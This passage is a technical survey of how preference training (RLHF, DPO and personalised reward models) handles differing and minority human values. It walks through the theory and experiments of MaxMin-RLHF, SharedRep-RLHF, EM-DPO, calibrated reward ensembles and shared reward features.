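$$\text{error} \le 2KQ^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2(2 + dv^2 + \epsilon v)}\right), \qquad \epsilon \le \frac{1}{16\,v\,(Z+2)}$$

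Here ε is the amount of scatter the proof allows, measured in units of v. The number of pairs Q doesn't appear in the exponent. If v stays fixed, so does the largest permitted ε, and more data only raises the factor Q² in front, so the guarantee, taken literally, gets worse with every additional pair.

The bound gets worse with more pairs because the proof adds up the chances of an unlucky draw, and each pair adds another chance. The model itself surely doesn't get worse in this way. The exponential improvement with Q therefore comes entirely from the assumption that the sides get narrower as Q grows. With v = 1/(32√Q) and Z = 4, the largest ε is √Q/3, which makes the exponent about −Q/36, slightly better than the theorem's −Q/45. With v = 1/(4√Q), the widest that the general version allows, the exponent is about −Q/2,676, and ten values would require roughly 76,000 pairs per side instead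 of 880.

Under the narrower condition, the centres of a value's two sides are a distance of 2 apart, while a typical statement is at most 0.07 from its own centre. Someone who saw a single example from each side could sort nearly all the others correctly, so the amount of data per value hardly limits learning. The logarithm is better understood as describing geometry. For a given Q, the guarantee can cover more values if v² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log K.

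The value directions also have to be almost exactly at right angles. Im and Li extend the theorems to approximately orthogonal values, but with Z = 4 the extension allows a dot product of at most about 0.0013 between two directions. Political conservatism and support for gun rights, two of the values in their experiments, probably overlap by more than that. Overlap can help, though, because when two statements are close together and have the same preferred answer, training on one helps the model learn the other. A dataset of related values could therefore be easier to learn than the theorem suggests.

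### The persona experiments

The experiments used Anthropic's persona statements, which a language model wrote. Im and Li randomly chose 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, trained on 90% of the statements for each, which gives a Q of about 450, and tested on the remaining 10%. They trained their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, once by changing only the final layer, as in the theory, and once by changing all its parameters. They also fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B on up to eight personas.

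In all three models, more personas went with slower learning or more errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell more slowly and accuracy rose more slowly as K increased, on both the training and the test statements. Mistral and Qwen had these results at the end of training:

| Personas (K) | Mistral test error | Mistral training margin | Qwen test error | Qwen training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
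| 1 | 0.0% | 1.991 | 0.0% | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.873 | 2.7% | 0.600 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.848 | 9.8% | 0.435 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.731 | 18.3% | 0.232 |

At a fixed Q, the bound on the error is proportional to K, so a straight line is the natural comparison. A line fitted to the four points in the table has an R² of 0.95 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A curve in log K fits slightly better for Mistral (0.96) and nearly as well for Qwen (0.96), and four points are too few to tell the two shapes apart.

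The choice of personas could also account for some of the pattern. Each K had its own random selection, so the runs differ in which values they contain as well as in how many. The single persona at K = 1 was belief in rule utilitarianism, a fairly well-defined position. The set of eight included a desire to be more creative and a willingness to give up being helpful, honest and harmless for now to be more so in the long run. Some personas must be harder to recognise than others. Repeating each K with several random selections would have separated the effect of the number of personas from the effect of which ones were chosen.

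Training time is another possible cause. Under the theory, each value's margin grows at a speed proportional to 1/K, so a model that learns eight values needs eight times as long to reach the same margins as a model that learns one. In the Llama-2 experiments of the 2024 version, Im and Li compared margins after the same number of training steps. A model with more values would have smaller margins at that point even if it would eventually learn them all perfectly.

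Judging by the table, insufficient training seems to explain a large part of Qwen's test error and a smaller part of Mistral's. Qwen's training margin dropped by 64% between K = 1 and K = 8, so it had learned its training statements much less thoroughly, and longer training might have removed many of its test errors. Mistral's margin dropped by only 13%, yet its test error rose from zero to 5.6%. Mistral's average margins were also well above log 3, the limit up to which the theorems apply.

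The experiments varied K but kept Q at about 450 per side, so they don't test how much more data each additional value needs. At Q = 450, the bound is about 18 (1,800%) for one value and 294 (29,400%) for sixteen. The measured errors were far lower, but this can't confirm the formula, since any result would have been consistent with it.

### Do real embeddings look like this?

Im and Li also checked the geometry on real models. In Llama-2-7B, embeddings of statements from different personas were highly similar on average, as expected if they shared a large component. After Im and Li subtracted this component, the average similarity between different personas was close to zero. This supports the idea that values have roughly separate directions.

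This evidence supports the exact conditions less strongly. If l_b is at most 1/2, the average cosine similarity between statements from two different values is at most 0.2, where 1 means the same direction. A high similarity therefore suggests that the common component is larger than the theorems allow.

The embeddings are also too widely scattered to meet the theorem's conditions. Im and Li scaled them to an average length of about 1 and found that the average squared distance from a persona's centre was 0.227. The theorem's conditions limit the corresponding quantity, dv², to at most 0.005. The measured value is about 46 times that limit, and the real gap is slightly larger because the two figures are scaled differently.

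The scatter also differs by direction. Im and Li report an overall size of 0.058 for the covariance matrix, which describes these differences. Together with the 0.227 figure, this suggests that most of the scatter lies in about 15 of the 4,096 directions. If statements about risk vary mainly in a few ways, such as whether they mention money or health, the relevant noise is much more concentrated than it would be in a spherical cloud.

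The persona data break two more conditions. With Q = 450, the theory allows the space to have at most 2,250 dimensions, but these models have 4,096. The theory also allows two values to share at most one response word, but all personas use the same two, "Yes" and "No". The second violation may do little harm, because each persona has equal numbers of statements where "Yes" and "No" are preferred, so the effects of one persona on another cancel out at the start of training.

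Real responses are also much longer than one word. Im and Li derive the dynamics for longer responses but don't prove a guarantee for them. The correlation between embeddings still appears in every term of the formula. The formula also gains terms that depend on the probabilities of individual words and on how similar the model's predictions are at different positions. The theory therefore fits a model better when it answers yes-or-no questions about itself than when it writes a page of advice.

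### Rare values, missing values and reversed answers

The theorems don't cover minorities, because the data model gives each value the same number of pairs and each statement one correct answer. The equation for the reward margin is more general, so it can show what would happen without these restrictions.

Suppose a dataset covers ten values. Nine of them have 1,000 pairs per side, and the tenth, which matters mainly to a small religious community, has 100. Initial learning speed is proportional to the number of pairs, so the tenth value's margin at first grows a tenth as fast as the others. The value would still count as learned once its margin was positive, but the model's behaviour would have changed much less. The guarantee would also no longer apply. The proof relies on equal amounts of data to show that interference from values with a response word in common is weaker than the effect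 of a value's own pairs. If those other values have ten times as much data, the worst-case interference is stronger than the effect of the rare value's own pairs. In balanced data most of this interference would cancel, so the rare value might still be learned.

People whose value has no pairs in the training data are worse off. If that value's direction is at right angles to all the others, training affects it only through the common component, and in balanced data those effects also cancel. Its margin stays near zero however many pairs the dataset contains about other values. The theorems cover only new statements about the K values in the training data, so they don't apply here. The only kind of dataset growth that helps people who hold the missing value is adding a cluster for it.

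Carla likes taking risks and gives the opposite answers from Ana and Ben. Suppose people like her supply 20% of the answers about risk, on the same statements as everyone else. Preference sharing between her pair and the majority's is −2 and their embeddings are identical, so the two pairs pull the model in opposite directions, and the majority's margin starts to grow at 60% of its usual speed. Carla's margin on each statement is the negative of the majority's, so once the model has learned the majority's answers, it gets all of hers wrong.

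If risk is one of ten equally large value clusters and the model learns everything else perfectly, these mistakes make up 2% of all preference pairs. The model would meet the 5% target in the table of data requirements.

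## Separate reward models for separate groups

When a developer trains one reward model on both Carla's answers about risk and the majority's, the model learns the majority's preference and gets hers wrong. One remedy is to give people like her their own reward model. The developer then has to work out which people to group together, and a small group's reward model may have very little data to learn from.

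### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a method with two stages. The first sorts annotators into groups and fits the reward models:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices taken together.
3. Retrain each reward model on the preference pairs from the annotators now in its group.
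4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for data that mix several hidden sources. The dataset has to show which answers came from the same person, but nothing else about that person. The second stage trains the language model:

5. Calculate the average reward that the language model's responses earn from each group's reward model, and pick the group with the lowest.
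6. Update the language model toward that group's reward by reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Then return to step 5.

Together, these two steps pursue the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where r_u is the reward model of group u. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how well the worst-off do.

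Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with an impossibility theorem for single reward models. A pooled model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the population. Suppose a majority of 80% picks A 90% of the time and a minority of 20% picks A 10% of the time. The pooled figure is 74%, 16 points from the majority's figure and 64 points from the minority's. When there are two groups, each group's distance from the pooled figure is always the difference between the groups' figures multiplied by the other group's share.

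The theorem turns this distance into a lower bound on the alignment gap. This gap is how much a group loses, in reward minus the drift penalty, compared with having a language model trained for it alone:

$$\text{Align-Gap} \ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi} \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta)}{D^2}$$

Here η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how unusual its preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities. The other quantities describe the reward model's features and the training objective. The number of preference pairs doesn't appear, so more data can't close the gap. A minority's size also has a limited effect on the bound, since 1 − η rises only from 0.80 to 0.99 as the minority shrinks from 20% to 1% of the population.

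MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single language model, so it can't avoid a gap when groups want opposite things. It can only change how the groups share the loss.

### The first experiments

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive reviews. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because a single review could satisfy both groups.

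For a larger test with the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 played annotators with contrasting instructions. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on different mixtures of two groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

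Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is 68.6% for the even mixture and 68.9% for the ten-to-one mixture, so a developer who tracked only this average would notice nothing wrong.

The EM procedure sorted all the simulated annotators into the right groups after four rounds on each of three datasets. The annotators were copies of GPT-4, each following one of two instructions, and real people are probably harder to sort.

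GPT-4 then compared the finished models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Judged by the minority's preferences on one dataset, MaxMin-RLHF won 60.0% of comparisons, against 45.1% for a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one split of annotators. But MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned from an even split, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on the same even split, which won 52.0%. On the other two datasets, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the corresponding group was only two or three points. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so these results are weak evidence. They also don't show how well MaxMin-RLHF works when the minority is small.

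### When the worst-off group is also the smallest

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20%. MaxMin-RLHF's reviews suited smaller minorities less well, and only a minority of about 20% came close to parity with the majority.

The weakness is step 3, which trains each reward model only on its own group's pairs. If rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, the bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs from that group. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a 1% minority supplies 100, so its bound is ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. If this group is also the worst off, step 6 trains the language model on the least reliable reward model. Recruiting more annotators helps, unlike with a pooled reward model, but 99 of every 100 recruits improve only the majority's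 reward model.

SharedRep-RLHF lets the majority's answers contribute to the minority's reward model. It splits a group's reward parameters θ_u into two parts:

$$\theta_u = B\, w_u$$

All groups share the matrix B, whose K columns each represent one response quality. The K weights in w_u add up to 1 and show how much group u cares about each quality. Everyone's answers can help the model learn what a concise review looks like, so the minority's own answers are needed mainly to show how much conciseness matters to them. The rest of the method follows MaxMin-RLHF, except that the theoretical version also lowers rewards where the estimates are uncertain.

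Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for each group that shrinks with the square root of the total number of pairs instead of the group's own number. This can't hold for every group without some further condition, because if a group contributed no pairs, its weights would remain unknown however much data the others supplied. The sharing must therefore still depend on the minority giving enough answers to estimate w_u.

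Their sample-complexity theorem gives two requirements, and the larger one sets the number of pairs:

- To come within ε of the best achievable value of the objective, the number of pairs has to grow in proportion to 1/ε², as in ordinary RLHF.
- To identify the worst-off group, it has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/Δ⁴. Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next, measured by how evenly each group's ideal language model would spread its output over the possible responses.

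Halving Δ therefore multiplies the number of pairs sufficient under the theorem by about sixteen. Fewer may be enough, because confusing two groups that are almost equally badly off should usually do little harm.

The experiments covered film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue, and assumed that group membership was known. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority gave 30% of its weight to brevity and 70% to positive sentiment. In the maths task, the majority cared mostly about brevity (80%) and a little about correctness (20%), while the minority cared mostly about a Socratic style that proceeds by guiding questions (80%) and a little about correctness (20%). The table shows the minority's average scores on these two tasks:

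| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A MaxMin model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. SharedRep did better than MaxMin at every minority share on reviews, but on maths it did better only at minority shares up to 10%. Once a minority has enough data of its own, sharing features with a majority that wants something different may worsen the minority's results.

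Other parts of the maths results are harder to explain. MaxMin did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep's score fell slightly as the minority supplied more data. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, but results probably vary much more than that between training runs.

It is also unclear why sharing helped. B had two columns for the reviews and sixteen for the maths problems, so each of the two groups could have had its own column. The shared model could therefore represent any two separate reward models, and sharing did not reduce the number of parameters to learn. The benefit may have come from training, because the majority's pairs also adjust the columns that the minority's reward model uses.

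### How many groups?

With too few groups, a minority can end up without its own reward model. Suppose annotators fall into groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the developer allows for only two. If the 10% are grouped with the 30%, they supply a quarter of that reward model's data, which brings back the pooling problem on a smaller scale. Step 5 can't protect them because no reward model represents them. EM may also fail to separate small groups, because it searches for the grouping that makes all the recorded choices most probable. Splitting a large group with mild internal differences may raise that probability more than separating a few people with very different preferences.

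With too many groups, each has little data. Dividing 12,000 answers between two equal groups gives each 6,000, but dividing them among fifty leaves 240 each, and the error bound becomes five times as large.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis suggest trying several numbers of groups and comparing the results on a validation set, which contains many answers from a few diverse users. They chose four groups for both of their simulated datasets, although one contained only three types of user. Accuracy didn't clearly show how many groups to use, so they relied on reward margins, which hardly rose beyond four groups. This method can't detect a minority that is missing from the validation set. Memory use also grows in proportion to the number of groups, and computing time grows at least as fast.

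Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid sorting people into groups. They look for a small set of reward functions, an ensemble, whose votes match the annotators' votes. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between the two shares is at most ε on average:

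$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{p}(x, y_1, y_2) - p^*(x, y_1, y_2)\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The number of reward functions needed is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed squared error, and doesn't depend on the number of annotators. In a simplified case, suppose the ensemble is given the exact preferences of k annotators drawn at random. If a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared error in the ensemble's estimate of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). So 25 reward functions are enough for an ε of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points.

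But an ensemble can meet this target without representing a small minority. Leaving out a group that makes up 2% of annotators changes the ensemble's vote on any pair by at most 2 percentage points, a squared difference of at most 0.0004, even if the group disagrees with everyone else on every pair. To guarantee that such a group is represented, ε would have to be below 0.0004, which by the same argument would take more than 600 reward functions.

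Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with the population much more often than necessary. If the cutoff is eleven times the lowest achievable disagreement rate, plus a margin that depends on ε, outliers hold at most a tenth of the ensemble's weight. Removing them is meant to exclude views that most annotators would strongly reject. But the measure ignores whether a view is harmful, so it could also exclude a harmless minority that differs on many subjects, though it would probably keep one that differs on only a few.

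Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares. The practical method adds reward models one at a time and trains each on the remaining errors. In experiments, these ensembles were better calibrated than the best possible single deterministic reward. That is a modest standard, because a deterministic reward represents a 70-to-30 split between two responses as 100 to 0.

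The developer then trains one language model for each reward function. The system can show the user answers from several of these models, choose a model that suits the user, or pick one at random according to the weights. If it picks at random, someone whose view has 2% of the weight would get a matching answer about one time in fifty.

### Can anyone find the hidden groups?

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble may combine preferences in ways that no real person does. Suppose 20% of annotators prefer riskier investment advice, and 20% prefer an answer that quotes scripture. The vote on each pair of answers would be the same whether these were the same people or two separate minorities. Halpern and colleagues therefore don't try to recover the real groups.

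MaxMin-RLHF can tell these cases apart if annotators answer both questions, because it links all the answers from one person. If every annotator answers only once, there is nothing to link. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary choices can then be insufficient, even with infinitely many annotators. In their example, half the population has one set of preferences and the other half has exactly the opposite. If the first half prefers A by a reward difference of t, the share of people who choose A is

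$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is true of every pair, so the population looks as if nobody had any preferences.

The same algebra can hide unequal groups. If 60% of people have one set of preferences and 40% have the opposite, the share choosing A is 0.4 + 0.2σ(t). If 20% have the first set and 80% are indifferent, the share is also 0.4 + 0.2σ(t). The same data could therefore come from a population in which 40% want the opposite of what the rest want, or from one in which no one has opposing preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the closely related question of whether disagreement in binary data comes from lasting differences between people, from judgments that a forced choice hides, or from both.

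The proof relies on exact opposites. A minority whose preferences don't mirror anyone else's may still leave a detectable trace in binary data.

Offering a third response removes the ambiguity. Suppose the options are cautious, moderate and risky advice. Half the population prefers caution and the other half risk, each by a reward difference of 3 per step. About 47.6% choose the cautious answer, 47.6% the risky one, and 4.7% the moderate one. An indifferent population would choose each answer a third of the time, although both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair.

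The general theorem comes from econometrics. Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 that if infinitely many users each choose once among three options, their choices are enough to recover the distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the features vary enough across responses, that the options people see don't depend on their preferences, and that the distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails.

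Many binary answers from each person would also work. Determining someone's preferences completely requires a number of varied comparisons that grows with the number of parameters in the reward model, which could be thousands. Sorting people into a few groups can take far fewer comparisons.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO combines EM with DPO to train one language model per group, without separate reward models. It begins with K copies of the starting model, assumes that all groups are equally large, and then repeats two steps.

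The first step calculates the probability that annotator i belongs to group k, given all of that annotator's choices:

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

Here η_k is the current estimate of the group's share, and P_k is the probability of a choice according to the group's language model. The second step sets each group's share to the average probability that an annotator belongs to it. It then trains each group's language model on all annotators' choices, weighting each choice by the probability that its annotator belongs to that group. EM-DPO can therefore represent uncertainty about which group an annotator belongs to, unlike MaxMin-RLHF, which assigns each annotator to a single group.

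Suppose two groups are equally large, and the first group's model gives an annotator's choice a probability of 60% while the second group's model gives it 40%. After one such answer, the probability that the annotator belongs to the first group is 60%. After ten such answers, it is about 98%.

One experiment tested the value of a third option with simulated users, each of whom made a single choice. The users had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites:

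| Method | First type (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third type (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Each type's accuracy is that of the ensemble model that suited it best. The third option helped the two opposed types, but their accuracy remained far below what was possible with known types and more data. The third type did slightly worse. A choice among three provides more information than a choice between two, so the gain may not come entirely from solving the identification problem.

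In another experiment, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 binary questions based on opinion polls. Replacing a single DPO model with EM-DPO raised accuracy for British users, the smallest group at 15%, from 68.1% to 71.0%, but lowered it for Indonesian users from 73.2% to 71.5%. The users' answers were drawn from national poll results, so the data contained differences between countries but apparently no minorities within a country that persisted across questions.

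### Rewards, regret and who counts as worst off

Some developers need a single final language model for all groups. Chidambaram and colleagues train such a model to minimise the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the reward it loses compared with having its own model. Training starts with equal weights for all groups and repeatedly raises the weight of groups with high regret.

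MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' rewards directly, but Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the choices they predict, but it can change the model that MaxMin-RLHF produces. In the earlier population, 80% prefer A by 0.5 and 20% prefer B by 4. If each group's less preferred response has a reward of 0, a model that writes A with probability q gives the majority an average reward of 0.5q and the minority 4(1 − q). Without the penalty for drifting, the lower of these is largest when q is 89%. If each group's favourite has a reward of 0 instead, the best q is 11%.

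Under the first convention, the majority counts as worst off for most values of q because it cares so little that no response can give it much reward. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a similar result, that in their setting the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal language model spreads its output most evenly. Their assumption of linear rewards fixes the zero point, so groups can be compared, but it doesn't show that the comparison is fair.

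Using regret avoids the problem, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its regret. In the example, minimising the largest regret always gives the 11% solution. Compared with a single DPO model, this approach reduced the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73 in the opinion-poll experiment and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment.

### Consistency or sample efficiency

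*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examines whether direct methods such as DPO can train one model for several types of user, rather than a separate model for each. It takes the average reward across types as the goal.

DPO relies on the reward that a language model's probabilities imply. When types differ, one model can imply only the average reward, which isn't enough to predict choices. In the example above, B's average reward is 0.4 higher than A's. If every user preferred B by 0.4, about 40.1% would choose A, but 50.2% of the actual population does.

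Shirali and colleagues find that using even minimal information about annotators can improve on ordinary DPO. With full feedback from every type of annotator, a direct method can be consistent, meaning that the trained model approaches the best possible one as the data grow. But they prove that no direct loss can be both consistent and sample-efficient, so a direct method either has an error that more data won't remove or makes poor use of the data. The theorem doesn't rule out fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the rewards, but that brings back the reward-modeling step that DPO was designed to avoid.

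### Learning from anonymised answers

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers individual users' rewards without knowing who gave which answer in the training data. The experiments use simulated driving and robots instead of language models.

The method represents each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers and, in every pair, subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds a few directions, at right angles to one another, along which these differences vary most. A new user answers some comparisons, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers well.

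The method works if people's rewards are approximately linear combinations of these few shared directions. Even then, the limits of anonymous binary data remain, because the method never recovers the original annotators' types or how common each type was. If an annotator had made the opposite choice, the difference between the chosen and rejected behaviours would only have changed sign, leaving the directions the same apart from a small effect on the average. The anonymous data mainly show how behaviours can differ, and the new user's answers show which differences matter to that user.

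This protects minorities from being outvoted, but only if the directions include what they care about. The developer has to set the number of directions in advance, so choosing too few could still leave a minority out.

The simulated users fit the assumption well, since each wanted one of a few objectives. In a kitchen where users wanted a robot to do one of three tasks, a pooled reward model predicted 53.2% of new users' choices. The method predicted 82.7% without annotator identities and 84.1% when it could use identities to learn its representation of behaviour. Identities made a much larger difference to whether robots trained on the inferred rewards did what the user wanted. The robots succeeded 24% of the time without identities and 80% with them, and with a fourth task the rates fell to 5% and 66%.

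## Shared reward features: when more users help each user

A pooled reward model goes against Carla's preferences on risk, and a separate reward model for people like her may have too little data. SharedRep-RLHF eases this problem for groups by learning response qualities from everyone's answers. A group's own answers are then needed mainly to estimate how much the group cares about each quality.

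Several methods from 2025 apply the same idea to individuals, by writing the reward of user u as

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each shared reward feature φ_k is a function that scores a response for one quality, such as riskiness. The user weights w_u express how much user u likes or dislikes each quality. Suppose the features are riskiness and politeness, Ana's weights are −2 and 1, and Carla's are 2 and 1, so only the riskiness weight differs between them. If two equally polite answers differ by 1 in riskiness, Ana picks the less risky one 88% of the time and Carla picks it 12% of the time.

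Three teams developed nearly the same model at about the same time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, contributed most of the theory. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF, and Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe.

### Features from everyone, weights from a few answers

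Training starts from a language model whose final layer outputs d numbers instead of one. Each preference pair carries an anonymous label for the annotator who judged it, and the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(w_u \cdot [\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)]\big)$$

Every training step adjusts both the features and the weights of the annotator whose choice it uses. Suppose the model already has the right signs for Ana's and Carla's weights on risk. When Ana picks the cautious answer, training lowers its riskiness score relative to the other answer's, because her weight is negative. When Carla picks the risky answer from the same pair, training raises that answer's riskiness score. Both choices widen the gap between the two scores, which helps the model recognise risk. In DPO, they would have pulled the model in opposite directions.

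For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution. With 32 features, there are only 32 weights to fit.

Learning the features is harder, because the data determine only the products of weights and features. Doubling every feature and halving every weight would fit equally well, as would many ways of mixing the features together. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They therefore build a table with a row for each user and a column for each preference pair, and use a singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that explain most of its variation. They take the starting values from these patterns, then penalize large weights to keep training stable.

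With too many features, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each annotator, and with too few, it will leave out some qualities. On PRISM, with 40 answers from each new user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six features. They suggest choosing the number at which further features explain little additional variation. A quality that only a small minority of users care about also explains little variation, so this rule could easily drop it.

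Restrictions on the weights can exclude people too. In LoRe, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Carla can't have a negative weight on caution, so LoRe can represent her only if it has learned a separate feature that rewards risk. PAL, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, places each user at an "ideal point" and scores responses by their distance from it. Barreto and colleagues note that because this point has to be a mixture of prototypes learned in training, PAL doesn't generalise to users whose ideal point lies outside the range of these mixtures.

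### More annotators or more answers?

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far the average loss in the training data can be from the average loss in the whole population. For m annotators who judge n pairs each, and any one fixed model, it is

$$\left|L_{\text{population}} - L_{\text{training}}\right| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right]$$

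The loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and g = ln(2/δ) grows as that probability approaches 1. V_within measures how much, on average, the loss varies between pairs for the same user. V_between measures how much users differ in their average loss.

Only V_within is divided by n, the number of answers per annotator. More answers from each annotator give a better estimate of how well the model serves these people, but they don't show whether other people resemble them. Only increasing the number of annotators, m, reduces that uncertainty, and with enough annotators the bound falls in proportion to 1/√m.

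Take the developer with money for 12,000 answers, and suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 5%:

| Annotators (m) | Answers each (n) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 300 | 0.084 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 12,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Even with unlimited answers from each of the 40 annotators, the bound would still be 0.084. For a fixed budget, the bound is always lowest when each annotator gives one answer.

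That advice is incomplete for a personalised model, because the bound describes how far a measured loss can be trusted and is little help in making that loss low. One answer is too little data to infer a user's 32 weights. A second bound, for the model that training selects, includes a measure of how many meaningfully different models training could have chosen from. This measure is larger for personalised models because they are more flexible. When users disagree, that flexibility can lower the best achievable loss enough to be worthwhile, but when they all agree it brings no benefit and may require more data.

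Both bounds apply to the average error across the population. That average can be within 0.006 even if the error is 0.28 for a group that makes up 2% of users and zero for everyone else.

### Tests on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues simulated users so they could control how much the users disagreed. They defined 13 measurable qualities of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each quality, with equal strength. In the standard setting, users had a 70% chance of liking any given quality, and 60 annotators judged about 61,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The reward model was trained only on their choices and had to learn its own features.

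Accuracy for 500 new users improved as the number of training annotators rose from 20 to 100. Accuracy for the training annotators themselves tended to fall, since the same features had to serve more people. The researchers kept the number of examples per annotator roughly constant, so the run with 100 annotators also had five times as much training as the run with 20. Some of the gain for new users may have come from the extra training.

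New users also had to answer enough questions. A pooled reward model predicted 62.6% of their choices, and the personalised model with 32 features had these results:

| Answers from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five answers or fewer, a user would have been better off with the pooled model. The figure for 30 answers is also uncertain by almost eight points either way.

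Barreto and colleagues also tested whether the features need to come from training that distinguishes between annotators. They took the pooled reward model and refitted only its final layer for each new user, with ten answers. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as without adaptation. They conclude that features learned without knowing who gave which answer can't capture how people differ. This is plausible, but the final layer had 1,024 weights per user instead of 32, and that many weights are much harder to fit with ten answers.

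The 60 annotators in this experiment also gave unusually many training judgments, about 192,000 in total, or 3,200 each. The results therefore show what a new user can gain from a few answers after other people have each given thousands.

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), methods like these personalise unreliably because they estimate each user's weights without using patterns found in other users, and because they produce a single estimate without recording how uncertain it is. Starting from the typical user's weights would probably avoid the poor results when a user has given very few answers.

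However, when the system starts from the typical user, people with rarer preferences have to supply more evidence of them. Suppose 20% of people have Carla's weights and the rest have Ana's. After a newcomer picks the risky answer once, the probability that she is like Carla is 65%, and after a second time it is 93%. If only 2% of people are like Carla, the same two choices raise the probability to only 53%, and a third raises it to 89%.

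### Putting the answers in the prompt

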